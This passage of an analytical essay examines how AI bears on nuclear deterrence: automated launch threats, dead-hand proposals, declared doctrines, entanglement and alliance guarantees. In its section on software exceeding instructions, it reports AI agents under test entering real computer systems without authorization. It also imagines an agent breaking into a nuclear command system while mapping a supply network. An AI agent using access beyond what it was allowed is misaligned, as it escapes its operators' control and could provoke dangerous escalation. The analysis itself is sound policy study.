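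In the first survey, one group read that Putin would make the final decision. Another read that Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and that a computer would have the final say. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the second group also read that the automated system was switched on.

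The second survey dropped the sentences about who had the final say, since a real system might have an override. The third survey used the same wording with Members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were few MPs, each saw both versions, in random order. The table shows what changed when the threat was automated.

| Survey | Respondents | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO acted | Willingness to back down | Belief that Russia might use them by accident |
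|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, September 2023 | 800 | Up 12.3 points | Higher | Up over 13 points |
| Public, February 2024 | About 1,060 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| MPs, October 2024 | 117 | No change, at about 39% | Up about 9 points | No significant change |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent in each group supported using force. Another group received a vaguer threat, which was less credible and less effective than either explicit one.

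Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to also harm Russia by making the British more afraid of it and more willing to spend on defence. They found no significant difference between the automated threat and an ordinary nuclear threat. They think this is partly because fear of Russia was already high in both groups.

The MPs' answers are the hardest to explain. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support using force when the threat was automated, a net change of roughly ten people, but they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less certain of their estimates for the unfamiliar system. But if the estimated risk is 39 per cent in both cases, greater uncertainty matters only to someone who dislikes uncertainty itself. They also suggest that an unprecedented machine gives politicians a better excuse for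 backing down. A third possibility is that MPs who saw both versions guessed what the researchers were looking for, though that should probably have raised their estimate of the risk as well.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August article for a wider audience. The evidence covers one country's response to one crisis, with an aggressor that has made nuclear threats before and once built a partly automated system. The threats compared are explicit, and intelligence agencies have confirmed their existence. Each of these conditions may affect the results.

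### Whether a government would believe it

In a crisis, an enemy would find it very hard to confirm that a state's launch system was automated. The state would not show its source code to an enemy that might find a weakness in it. Even a demonstration would prove only that the system could launch automatically, since the leader might have kept a secret override. He would have good reason to keep one, because ideally he would still be able to stop a launch while the enemy believed he could not.

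A state may also be tempted to bluff, since claiming to have automated its weapons may bring some of the benefit without the danger, and its opponents know this. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the claim can have an effect even if opponents aren't certain it is true. Spies or intercepted messages might support it, and a leader who was losing a war might seem desperate enough to mean it. Still, doubt should weaken the threat. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the claim's perceived likelihood, a public that gave the claim a one-in-three chance of being true would raise its estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 4 points instead of 12.

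The survey may also be a poor predictor of what leaders would do. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public generally responded to changes in a scenario in the same way. They also cite work showing that leaders consider public opinion when they decide whether to use force. But other studies have found large gaps between elites and the public in their baseline support for using nuclear weapons, and few MPs would take part in the decision. A prime minister would have intelligence briefings and allies to consult, and would have to live with the result.

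The MPs' estimate of 39 per cent is another reason for caution. Under the deterrence model, a risk that high should stop anyone who stands to lose more than about 1.6 times what they could gain. For most people, the loss from a nuclear attack on Britain would surely exceed that, so an ordinary threat should already have persuaded nearly all the MPs who took the number literally. Such survey answers are probably weaker evidence of how often a government would give way than of automation making a threat somewhat more frightening.

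A government could also look for actions that wouldn't trigger an automated launch. The threat in the survey covered missiles and strike aircraft, so NATO might send ground troops or try to disable the sensors. A human opponent can decide that this violates the spirit of the warning, but a program might have no rule for it. Programmers could write broader rules, but those would also produce more false alarms.

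### What a malfunction would cost

If the machine launches by mistake, the threatener suffers the retaliation too. The earlier warning example used false-alarm rates of one in 10,000 days in peacetime and one in 100 days in a crisis. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 0.3 per cent at the peacetime rate and 26 per cent at the crisis rate. If every alarm led to a launch, and the launch meant a loss of 19 for the threatener, its expected loss would be about 0.06 at the peacetime rate and 4.9 at the crisis rate.

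The benefit is much smaller. If the nine-point change among MPs meant a nine-point rise in the chance that Britain would give way, which is a generous assumption, the threat would gain 0.09, counting success as 1. Losses from false alarms would cancel nearly two-thirds of that benefit even at the peacetime rate, and the crisis rate would make the loss more than fifty times as large. This calculation leaves out the launch that would follow if NATO defied the threat.

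The trigger in the survey would probably be more error-prone than the one in this example because it includes strike aircraft, and software would have to distinguish an attack from an exercise or a routine patrol. Hackers might also cause a launch, perhaps to start a war between two of their enemies. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the danger of rapid failure to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value in minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could reverse a nuclear launch.

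Fear of an accident may still help the side making the threat, because its opponent would suffer too. But automating the threat increased this fear among the public respondents but not among the MPs, so the people with more influence over policy seem to feel less of this pressure.

Most leaders therefore have good reason not to automate. The danger comes from a leader who expects to lose power, or a war, unless he gambles. He already has very little to gain by waiting, and he might accept a risk that would look absurd to anyone else. A threat of automated launch would test NATO's promise to its members, and Schwartz and Horowitz want the alliance to practise its response in war games. They also suggest an international ban and sanctions against states that automate.

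### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, want automation mainly for retaliation. In 2019 they argued that new weapons were leaving a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could approach along routes that radars don't cover.

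Lowther and McGiffin considered three other solutions and saw serious drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, including missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles near its rivals' borders, so that both sides would be frightened enough to negotiate. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand and direct the forces to carry one out. Unlike Perimeter, it would not have to wait for nuclear explosions.

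*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years later, described the design in more detail. After taking office, the president would go through a series of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response itself. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree at each step, and if they disagreed, the system would bring in a person.

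The preparation is the best part of the proposal. Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so they would face a real attack without having practiced the decision. But a president can rehearse without automating anything. A response chosen months earlier might also be wrong when an attack comes, for instance if intelligence suggested that a rogue commander had fired the missiles. In manual mode, the president could take that into account.

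In a crisis, the president would switch the system to automatic mode and tell the adversary. This closely resembles an idea that the Soviet leadership declined to adopt in the 1980s. The switch would make the system a commitment device, because the president could no longer hesitate. The system's algorithms could also agree with one another and still be wrong, as two sensors can when they share an error.

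O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the claim that time is running out. He argues that over long distances, hypersonic gliders are slower than ordinary intercontinental missiles, so they give a president more warning, even if their targets are harder to predict. Russia's Poseidon torpedo can't reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been for decades. O'Brien also doubts that software could follow a war in which the enemy was feeding it false data and destroying its sensors. In the board game Go, which Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned as a game a program mastered, both players can see every piece.

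The most important objection to automated launch is that some American missile submarines are always at sea and could retaliate. Horowitz told Field that a country with a secure second strike can tolerate faster attacks because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin answer that relying on a second strike means accepting the first, with many American deaths and possibly the loss of the country's leaders. But an automatic launch wouldn't stop the incoming missiles either. It could save American missiles from being destroyed in their silos and ensure that the launch order was given even if the country's leaders had been killed. If a rival already expects the submarines to retaliate, automated launch may add little deterrence.

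This reply works only if the submarines stay hidden, which specialists dispute, and receive an order. O'Brien proposes mobile command posts, more backup equipment and restoring in-flight refuelling to the president's aircraft. He also suggests a letter of last resort, in which a leader tells a submarine's captain what to do if the government no longer exists. Like Lowther and McGiffin's system, the letter records a decision in advance. It also makes an unauthorized launch easier, because the crew can fire without a fresh order. But a hidden submarine could spend days making sure the government was gone, while an automatic system would have only minutes.

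## Nuclear doctrine and AI-enabled attack

A state can make a nuclear threat without automating anything, by announcing when it might use its nuclear weapons. Most nuclear-armed states publish such a statement, called a declared doctrine. They use it to warn adversaries which acts are most dangerous and to reassure countries that do not intend to commit them. The doctrine does not bind the leader, who can hold back when a stated condition occurs or use nuclear weapons when none has.

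Governments have to decide how precisely to say which attacks could lead to nuclear retaliation. If the line is clear, an enemy knows how far it can safely go, and a government that does nothing when someone crosses it looks weak. A vague line avoids both problems but is easier to misread. It can still deter, since even a small chance of retaliation may be enough. But no doctrine can deter an attack that nobody intended, and AI software may hit a target that its operators don't know serves an enemy's nuclear forces.

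### Russia and the United States

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's official English version, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), never mentions AI, but three of its five conditions for possible nuclear use could cover an AI-enabled attack.

Under its nuclear doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. It may also do so if an enemy's actions affect critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. The doctrine does not specify a method, so a bomb, a jammer or a cyberattack run by AI could all qualify. The 2020 version had a similar condition. Russia may also respond to reliable data on a "massive" launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons that have crossed its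 border. Nobody outside the Russian government knows how many drones would count as massive. AI pilots could make it cheap to send hundreds of them, including many that carry no weapon.

Russia also relaxed its general condition for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the 2020 text required a threat to "the very existence of the state", while the new one requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* interprets the change as an attempt to frighten NATO countries out of helping Ukraine. It concludes that Russia has lowered its declared threshold without making nuclear use in that war more likely.

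A later attack supports this reading. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones launched from trucks inside Russia hit strategic bombers at several air bases. Ukraine's security service said that drones that lost their signal continued under AI guidance. The drones had not crossed the border, but the bombers were part of Russia's nuclear forces, so Putin could have cited the doctrine's condition on infrastructure. He responded with conventional strikes. This is only one case, and losing some bombers is much less serious than losing the system that carries launch orders.

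The American position is more explicit about command systems. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* states that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples are attacks on civilians or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. An AI-run cyberattack that disabled the warning satellites would fit this description even if it killed no one.

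Officials have never said how serious such an attack would have to be. At the review's launch, the deputy defense secretary said the new wording was stabilizing and would make nuclear use by anyone less likely. Another official refused to discuss whether a massive cyberattack would qualify, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). In a critique, NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, called the addition unprecedented because the 2010 review had used the same phrase about extreme circumstances without extending it in this way.

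The argument for the wording is that an enemy would have more reason to try to disable the command system if it did not fear nuclear retaliation. The Atlantic Council's *A five pillar plan to deter strategic attacks* (2025) therefore recommends a flexible declared policy, backed by flexible forces, to deter non-nuclear attacks with severe consequences. But a president might not know who had carried out a cyberattack, and an enemy might doubt that the president would start a nuclear war over a failed network. The threat is more believable when the attack seems to be preparation for a missile strike.

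The 2018 wording matters again because the Trump administration does not plan to replace it. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March that the declared policy of the first Trump term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In August he and Admiral Correll of STRATCOM confirmed that declared policy would not change, as Liang (2026) reports in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. They did not make clear whether that policy is the 2018 text or the Biden administration's 2022 review, the last formal one. The two differ little on attacks against command systems. Biden's review aimed to move towards declaring that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack, but it also allowed for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear strategic attack.

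The Pentagon is conducting a less formal nuclear strategy review that may matter more in practice. Colby wants limited nuclear options because he thinks political leaders would probably refuse to use the largest ones. Smaller weapons could make a threat of nuclear retaliation for a non-nuclear attack more believable, but also more tempting to carry out. Liang notes that the officials gave little indication whether new weapons would be for starting a nuclear conflict or responding to one. Colby has since denied wanting more emphasis on regional nuclear weapons and said he expects no radical change in doctrine, according to Calea Europeană's *Pentagon*. On 24 November two senators asked the Pentagon to answer questions about its plans by 15 December, Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans* reports.

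### China, India, Pakistan and North Korea

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. It repeated the pledge in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. Taken literally, the pledge rules out a nuclear response to any non-nuclear attack, even an attack that used AI to disable China's command system. American officials have often doubted that China would keep the pledge while conventional weapons were destroying its nuclear missiles, and Chinese strategists have debated whether such an attack should count as nuclear first use.

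China's no-first-use pledge also relies on accurate warning. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's missile force, as saying that China could react within a few minutes and retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. China would arguably be keeping its promise if the warning were true, since the enemy would have fired first, but it would break the promise by accident if the warning were false.

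India's 2003 doctrine also promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a major biological or chemical attack. India has announced no exception for cyberattacks or drones. In 2019 its defence minister said that whether India would keep the promise depended on circumstances. Some analysts think India is building the means to launch on warning, because it now stores some missiles in sealed canisters that let crews keep the warheads mounted. It has also reportedly discussed buying long-range warning radars from Russia. Su and colleagues write that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the Chinese or Indian efforts, although several nuclear states have explored it for early warning.

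Pakistan refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first, because it relies on them to offset India's larger conventional forces. It has never published a full doctrine. In the early 2000s General Khalid Kidwai, who ran its nuclear planning staff, told Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India took much of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilized it politically. AI-assisted operations could contribute to any of these, but Kidwai was describing large-scale effects that a single cyberattack would probably not produce.

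North Korea goes furthest, with a September 2022 law that requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This does not necessarily mean that a machine would give the order, since officers could follow a plan made in advance. But an enemy who used AI to locate North Korea's leader or break into his communications would meet the law's condition for a strike.

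| State | Declared position on answering a non-nuclear attack | Could an AI-enabled attack on its nuclear command system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Reserves the right in several listed cases | Yes, if it would disrupt retaliation |
| United States | Possible in extreme circumstances | Yes, the 2018 text names such attacks |
| Britain and France | Only in extreme cases of self-defence, with details left vague | Possibly |
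| China | Never uses nuclear weapons first | No |
| India | Only after a major biological or chemical attack | No |
| Pakistan | Rejects a no-first-use pledge | Possibly |
| North Korea | Permitted by law in several cases | Yes, the law requires a strike |

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons and publishes no doctrine.

### Promises to states without nuclear weapons

Nuclear states also make negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. China's is unconditional. The American one covers only states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it. Russia's 2024 doctrine contains no such promise. The doctrine also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. Russia also aims its deterrence at countries that provide territory or "resources"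 for aggression. On a broad reading, this could include a country that hosts the satellite stations or data centres behind an AI-assisted attack.

AI makes these promises harder to keep because it could allow a state without nuclear weapons to do damage that once required a great power's forces. In its 2018 review, the United States reserved the right to adjust its assurance as technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack develop and spread. Until it does, a treaty member in good standing that disabled American warning satellites should not face a nuclear response, although the same review lists an attack on those satellites as an extreme circumstance. The government has not explained which passage would prevail.

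Britain made a similar reservation in its 2021 Integrated Review, a statement of foreign and defence policy. It promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the treaty unless they were in material breach of it, but reserved the right to review the promise if weapons of mass destruction, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", made this necessary. An AI-run attack that shut down hospitals and the electricity grid for weeks might have such an impact, but the theft of military files would not. The reservation allows Britain to change its promise and does not itself permit a nuclear strike. It is unconfirmed whether the 2021 wording still stands.

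A leader can also give an assurance informally. In October 2026 President Trump ruled out using nuclear weapons in the war with Iran, saying, "No, I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to" (Rediff, *Trump rules out nuclear attack on Iran, but ground invasion possible*, 2026). The formal American promise probably does not cover Iran, which has no nuclear weapons but was found by the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency in June 2025 to have broken its inspection obligations. Trump could take back an interview remark more easily than a published policy.

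### How a conventional attack can look nuclear

Doctrines distinguish nuclear from non-nuclear attacks, but nuclear and conventional missions often share sensors, communications links, bases or weapons. This sharing is called entanglement, and it means that an attack on the equipment used for one mission also affects the other. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment has pointed out that American satellites built to detect nuclear missiles also help defend against conventional ones. An enemy in a conventional war therefore has a good reason to attack these satellites.

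Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting over an island with conventional weapons. The attacker's planning software recommends disabling a satellite ground station because it guides the defender's anti-ship missiles. The software has no record that the station also relays warnings of nuclear attack. An officer approves it along with dozens of other targets, and a cyberattack shuts it down.

The defender's leaders see that they have lost part of their warning system in the middle of a war. An enemy planning a nuclear first strike would begin this way, so the leaders move their missile trucks out of garrison and tell crews to prepare. The attacker's satellites then see the trucks leaving, and its software reports that the defender may be about to launch. Each government now has evidence that the other is preparing for nuclear war, although neither is.

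How alarmed the defender should be depends on why an enemy might hit the station. Suppose the defender's leaders had put the chance of an imminent nuclear strike at 1 per cent, and that an enemy planning one would attack the station nine times in ten. If an enemy planning only conventional operations would attack it half the time, because of the anti-ship missiles, an attack should raise the leaders' estimate only to about 1.8 per cent. If the station did nothing but nuclear warning, and an enemy planning only conventional operations would attack it one time in a hundred, an attack should raise the estimate to about 48 per cent.

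Sharing therefore gives the defender an innocent explanation for an attack on the station, which calm leaders would take into account. But it also makes the attack fifty times as likely in a conventional war, and leaders under fire may not be calm. Even if they judge the enemy's intentions correctly, they have still lost a sensor. If the station carried the satellite data, the defender must either ignore warnings from the radars alone or act on them. If it acts on them, the chance that an alarm is real falls from 99 to 50 per cent, using the earlier figures for a crisis.

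A government confident that its forces could survive a strike can ignore doubtful warnings and wait, but a less confident one may decide to launch on whatever warning it still has. Su and colleagues expect doubts about second-strike forces to push states towards launch on warning. AI that finds truck-mounted missiles and AI that attacks networks would therefore add to the same pressure.

AI also lets commanders attack more targets in less time, which raises the risk of hitting one that serves nuclear forces. If one in fifty of an enemy's communications sites secretly serves its nuclear forces, a campaign against 50 sites has about a 64 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them. Against 200 sites, the chance is 98 per cent. The same software could reduce the danger by searching intelligence for signs that a site has a nuclear role and sending doubtful cases to a person. This would work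 only if the attacker wanted to avoid such sites and could recognize them. States rarely say which of their sites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and some may prefer to keep an enemy uncertain in the hope of protecting their conventional forces too.

Cyber operations are even easier to misread, because spying on a network and preparing to disable it begin the same way. A defender who finds an intruder in a command network may not know whether the intruder is there to spy or to block a launch order. The intruder may not know that the network carries launch orders.

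### When software exceeds its instructions

After an ordinary cyberattack, investigators try to identify which computers were used and who controlled them. If the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal, they also need to know whether its operators wanted the result. An agent told to map an enemy's supply network might enter a nuclear command system because that was the quickest route to the data. In 2026, AI agents under test entered real computer systems outside the test without authorization, so developers cannot assume that an agent will stay within the systems they intended it to use.

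Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country it attacked might struggle to tell an accident from an ordered attack. Specialists in a US–China dialogue think either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

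The law of state responsibility is of limited help in a crisis. Under it, a government is generally responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, so it could not excuse an attack by blaming the software. But a leader deciding whether to launch cares less about legal blame than about whether missiles will follow, which depends on what the other government intended.

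The other government could say that the attack was an accident, but a guilty government would probably say so too. Suppose the victim thinks it equally likely that the attack was deliberate or accidental. If 95 per cent of innocent governments and 80 per cent of guilty ones would claim an accident, the claim lowers the chance that the attack was deliberate only from 50 to about 46 per cent. If the government instead shuts the agent down and hands over its records, which 60 per cent of innocent governments might do but only 5 per cent of guilty ones, the chance falls from 50 to about 8 per cent.

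Useful evidence would therefore have to be something a guilty government would not want to provide. An innocent government might be reluctant too, because the records could reveal how its agents work and which other networks they have entered. It would also need to have kept records that a foreign government could check within hours. A hotline can deliver a government's message quickly but doesn't verify it.

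A state could also deliberately attack a command network and blame a faulty autonomous agent. Each such lie would make it harder to convince other states that a later, real accident was unintended. A third country or a criminal group might also take over an agent and make its owner appear responsible.

### Whether machine speed forces a decision

Many analysts fear that AI will escalate conflicts faster than people can control them. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University gives a plausible example in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country interprets the response as an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. With software on both sides, several exchanges could take place within a minute.

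The usual reply is that leaders can pause. A nuclear launch still requires people almost everywhere, however fast software exchanges cyberattacks. Leaders face a deadline when enemy missiles may be about to destroy their own, and a damaged network does not by itself create one. Perry World House adds that new AI models change military risks only as fast as armed forces can absorb them, which takes years. Few officers are likely to connect an untested AI agent to weapons just because it is available.

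The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 offers some evidence for both views. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May. Within four days the two nuclear-armed states were attacking each other's air bases. One of India's BrahMos cruise missiles hit the Nur Khan base in Rawalpindi, near the centres that control Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

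The adviser's figure is plausible for the last part of the flight. A BrahMos travels at roughly a kilometre a second, so in 30 to 45 seconds it covers 30 to 45 kilometres, about as far as a ground radar might see a low-flying missile. But Pakistan did not have to make a nuclear decision in those seconds, because a single missile could not destroy its whole arsenal and the explosion would soon show whether the warhead was nuclear. Pakistan's leaders waited, and both sides agreed to stop fighting on 10 May. Politicians were still choosing what to signal during the fighting. Pakistan's army reportedly announced a meeting of the body that controls nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that one was taking place.

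AI's contribution is much less clear. Su and colleagues write that the BrahMos missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but their source is a blog post from a Pakistani think tank. The warning time was short because the missile is fast and the countries are close together, and it would have been just as short without AI. The two governments were able to stop after several days of rapid escalation, but the conflict does not show whether they could have stopped if automated systems had been choosing targets or responding to attacks.

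The Iran war is also weak evidence about nuclear escalation, because Iran has no nuclear weapons. Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, cited AI-directed strikes in that war as proof that AI now plays a key role in combat, though he is an official of a rival power and has his own reasons to say so. Whatever part AI played, political decisions still moved slowly. In October, American officials said Trump might order strikes before or after the November elections, two options that were weeks apart.

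Speed is therefore most dangerous because of what can happen before leaders are involved. If an automated exchange has disabled a warning network by the time a president hears of it, he can still pause, but he has less information and his opponent may be preparing to launch. Pausing is also harder for the leader of a state that keeps a small arsenal at a few known bases, because he may fear losing the arsenal in the first few minutes.

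## Guarantees to allies

A president whose own country is not under attack can often wait in a crisis, but an ally that is under attack may take the delay as a sign that help isn't coming. Extended deterrence has always had this weakness, because the government that needs the protection does not control the weapons that provide it. Military AI could make the problem worse in several ways and might ease it in a few. But in 2025 and 2026 allies had more obvious reasons than AI to doubt the American promise to defend them.

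### How a guarantee works

A guarantee usually starts with a treaty that promises less than people assume. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each then takes "such action as it deems necessary". In their 1953 treaty, the United States and South Korea each agreed to respond to an attack in accordance with its own constitutional processes. Neither text mentions nuclear weapons. American governments made the nuclear promise separately, through speeches, plans and deployments, which a president can change without amending a treaty.

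Consultation gives allies some idea of what a nuclear guarantee means in practice. In *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, van Hooft (2026) explains that NATO's Nuclear Planning Group lets European allies see how the United States plans for nuclear war and give their views on targets. Every NATO member except France belongs to it. South Korea has had a similar body, the Nuclear Consultative Group, since 2023. In *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age*, Sohn (2026) calls this group a meaningful first step but writes that the United States alone still decides on targets, the order in which it would use its weapons and the thresholds for escalation.

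Deployed US forces make the promise more believable, because an attacker would probably have to kill Americans. The US brigade in West Berlin was much too small to stop a Soviet invasion, but an essay in Project Syndicate credits it with helping to make the American threat work. By 1966 the United States also had over 7,000 nuclear weapons in western Europe (Creedon 2026, *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*). It had about 1,000 in South Korea at the peak and withdrew the last in 1991. Today it keeps a much smaller number of nuclear bombs in Europe, and its only nuclear weapons deployed in the Indo-Pacific are on submarines.

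Some European air forces train to drop US nuclear bombs under an arrangement called nuclear sharing. Hersman (2026) points out in *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea* that sharing gives an ally the means to carry out a decision but no authority to make it. A host government can refuse to let its pilots fly, but only the US president can authorize the bombs' use.

### Healey's five per cent

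Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, said that American retaliation needed only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Soviet Union, but 95 per cent to reassure the allies. These figures were not measurements, and Santoro and Glosserman (2016), in *Healey is Wrong*, question whether the remark still holds. But the difference makes sense, because the Soviet Union and the allies both had their own countries at stake. Even a small chance of retaliation was enough to stop Soviet leaders from attacking, while the allies, who relied on Washington for protection, were frightened by even a small chance that it would not keep its promise.

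The retaliation model from earlier gives a similar picture. Suppose that American forces would survive with probability 0.95 and that an order would get through with probability 0.95, but that the president would retaliate on behalf of an ally with a probability of only 0.10. The probability of retaliation is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.09

With the stakes given earlier, an attacker holds back if the chance of retaliation is above 5 per cent. Here it is 9 per cent, so the guarantee still deters. But the ally sees a 91 per cent chance that nobody would retaliate for its destruction. Even if the president were certain to retaliate, the total chance of retaliation would rise only to 90 per cent, so the United States could never meet Healey's 95 per cent standard if the ally took it literally.

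The probability of retaliation has to fall by about 45 per cent before deterrence fails. This would happen if the combined chance that forces survive and orders arrive fell from 90 to 50 per cent, if the chance that the president is willing to retaliate fell from 10 to about 5.5 per cent, or if each fell by 26 per cent.

The political fall seems much more likely. The United States has a large and varied arsenal, and the technical figure would fall to 0.50 only if the country lost much of that arsenal or lost contact with it. The figure for willingness is a guess about what one person would do in a situation no president has faced, and an election can replace that person. An adversary would find it hard to tell a president with 10 per cent willingness from one with 5 per cent.

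Deterrence can also fail without any change in the United States. If the attacker wanted the ally's territory twice as much (*V* = 2), the threshold would rise to about 0.095, and a 0.09 chance of retaliation would no longer deter it.

AI could raise or lower the president's willingness. Van Hooft writes that the United States has tried to make its guarantees believable partly by planning to destroy enemy missiles and by building missile defences, since a president would risk more for an ally if American cities were safer. If AI helped US forces find North Korea's mobile missiles, a president would have less to fear from defending Seoul. Raising willingness from 0.10 to 0.20 would double the chance of retaliation to 0.18. But China and Russia would worry that the same tracking worked on their own missiles. And if North Korea used AI to hide its launchers better, an American president might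 be less willing to defend Seoul.

### Less time and less to inspect

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) argues in detail that AI could strain alliances. He draws on historical comparisons and theories of alliance politics but does not test the argument directly. The table lists his main concerns and some that later events have raised.

| Possible effect of AI | Evidence so far |
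|---|---|
| Less time to consult allies | Exercises show faster targeting, but the effect on allies is reasoning |
| Assessments that allies cannot inspect | Past disputes over intelligence, and old opinion surveys |
| Some allies fall behind or withhold data | Earlier gaps in military technology |
| An ally's autonomous weapons draw in the guarantor | Reasoning only |
| Automated threats keep the guarantor out | Survey experiments in one country |
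| A supplier restricts systems that the ally relies on | Ukraine in 2026, outside any nuclear guarantee |
| Conventional weapons replace part of the guarantee | Ukraine's drone campaign, also outside any guarantee |

In 1962 the United States promised to consult its NATO allies before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances allowed. There would hardly have been time once missiles were in the air. Consultation is more useful in the hours or days beforehand, when allies can still argue about whether to raise alert levels, move aircraft or answer a limited attack.

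Lin-Greenberg expects AI to shorten this period. He describes a US exercise in which a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. Software sent another platform to identify it, picked the best weapon and passed the target to a destroyer. This was much faster than it would have been without AI. A similar system might report that a rival was about to move its mobile missiles out of their bases. Allies would then have to agree on a response before the missiles dispersed, and some allies might think any response would start a war.

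Consulting allies in time becomes harder as their number grows. Suppose each government has a 95 per cent chance of giving a clear answer within two hours, independently of the rest. South Korea alone would have a 95 per cent chance of answering in time, but the chance that all 31 members of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group would do so is only 20 per cent. If a shorter deadline cut each government's chance to 85 per cent, the chance that all 31 answered would be under 1 per cent. The US president can act without their answers, so a lack of time need not prevent retaliation, but allies would lose their say, which harms assurance more than deterrence.

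NATO hopes AI will help it make decisions. According to CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a 2024 NATO video presented AI as fundamental to "precise and timely decision-making". Earlier warning could give allies more hours to talk, and they could use that time better if they had already agreed on responses to the most likely crises. Hersman suggests permanently posting South Korean officers to STRATCOM's headquarters, which would help regardless of the software the command used.

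Allies may also distrust the software's estimates. Suppose an American system puts the chance of a Chinese attack at 70 per cent, and Washington asks Japan to accept more bombers at its bases. Japanese officials can ask an American analyst to explain his reasoning, but to check the software they would need the model, the data behind it and the raw intelligence. Governments usually share only finished reports, because raw intelligence can reveal what their sensors can detect.

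Such disputes happen without AI. In early 2022 the United States and Britain warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and French and German officials doubted it until shortly before the invasion. An assessment that nobody can explain would be easier still to dismiss, even if it was right. Trust in AI also varies between countries. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 13 per cent of people in Japan and 17 per cent in South Korea said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey. The respondents were members of the public who answered years before most of them had used a chatbot, so the figures are weak evidence of what officials think now.

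An enemy could use AI to damage trust between allies directly. Lin-Greenberg's example is a forged video of an allied leader questioning the value of the alliance. In 2019, criminals cloned a British energy executive's voice and tricked an employee into sending them hundreds of thousands of dollars. A government can call Washington to check a video, but its voters may panic first. A forgery is also easier to believe if it resembles something the leader has actually said. A fake video of an American president abandoning NATO would have been hard to believe in 2010, but by 2026 a president had publicly threatened to withdraw.

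### Data and unequal armies

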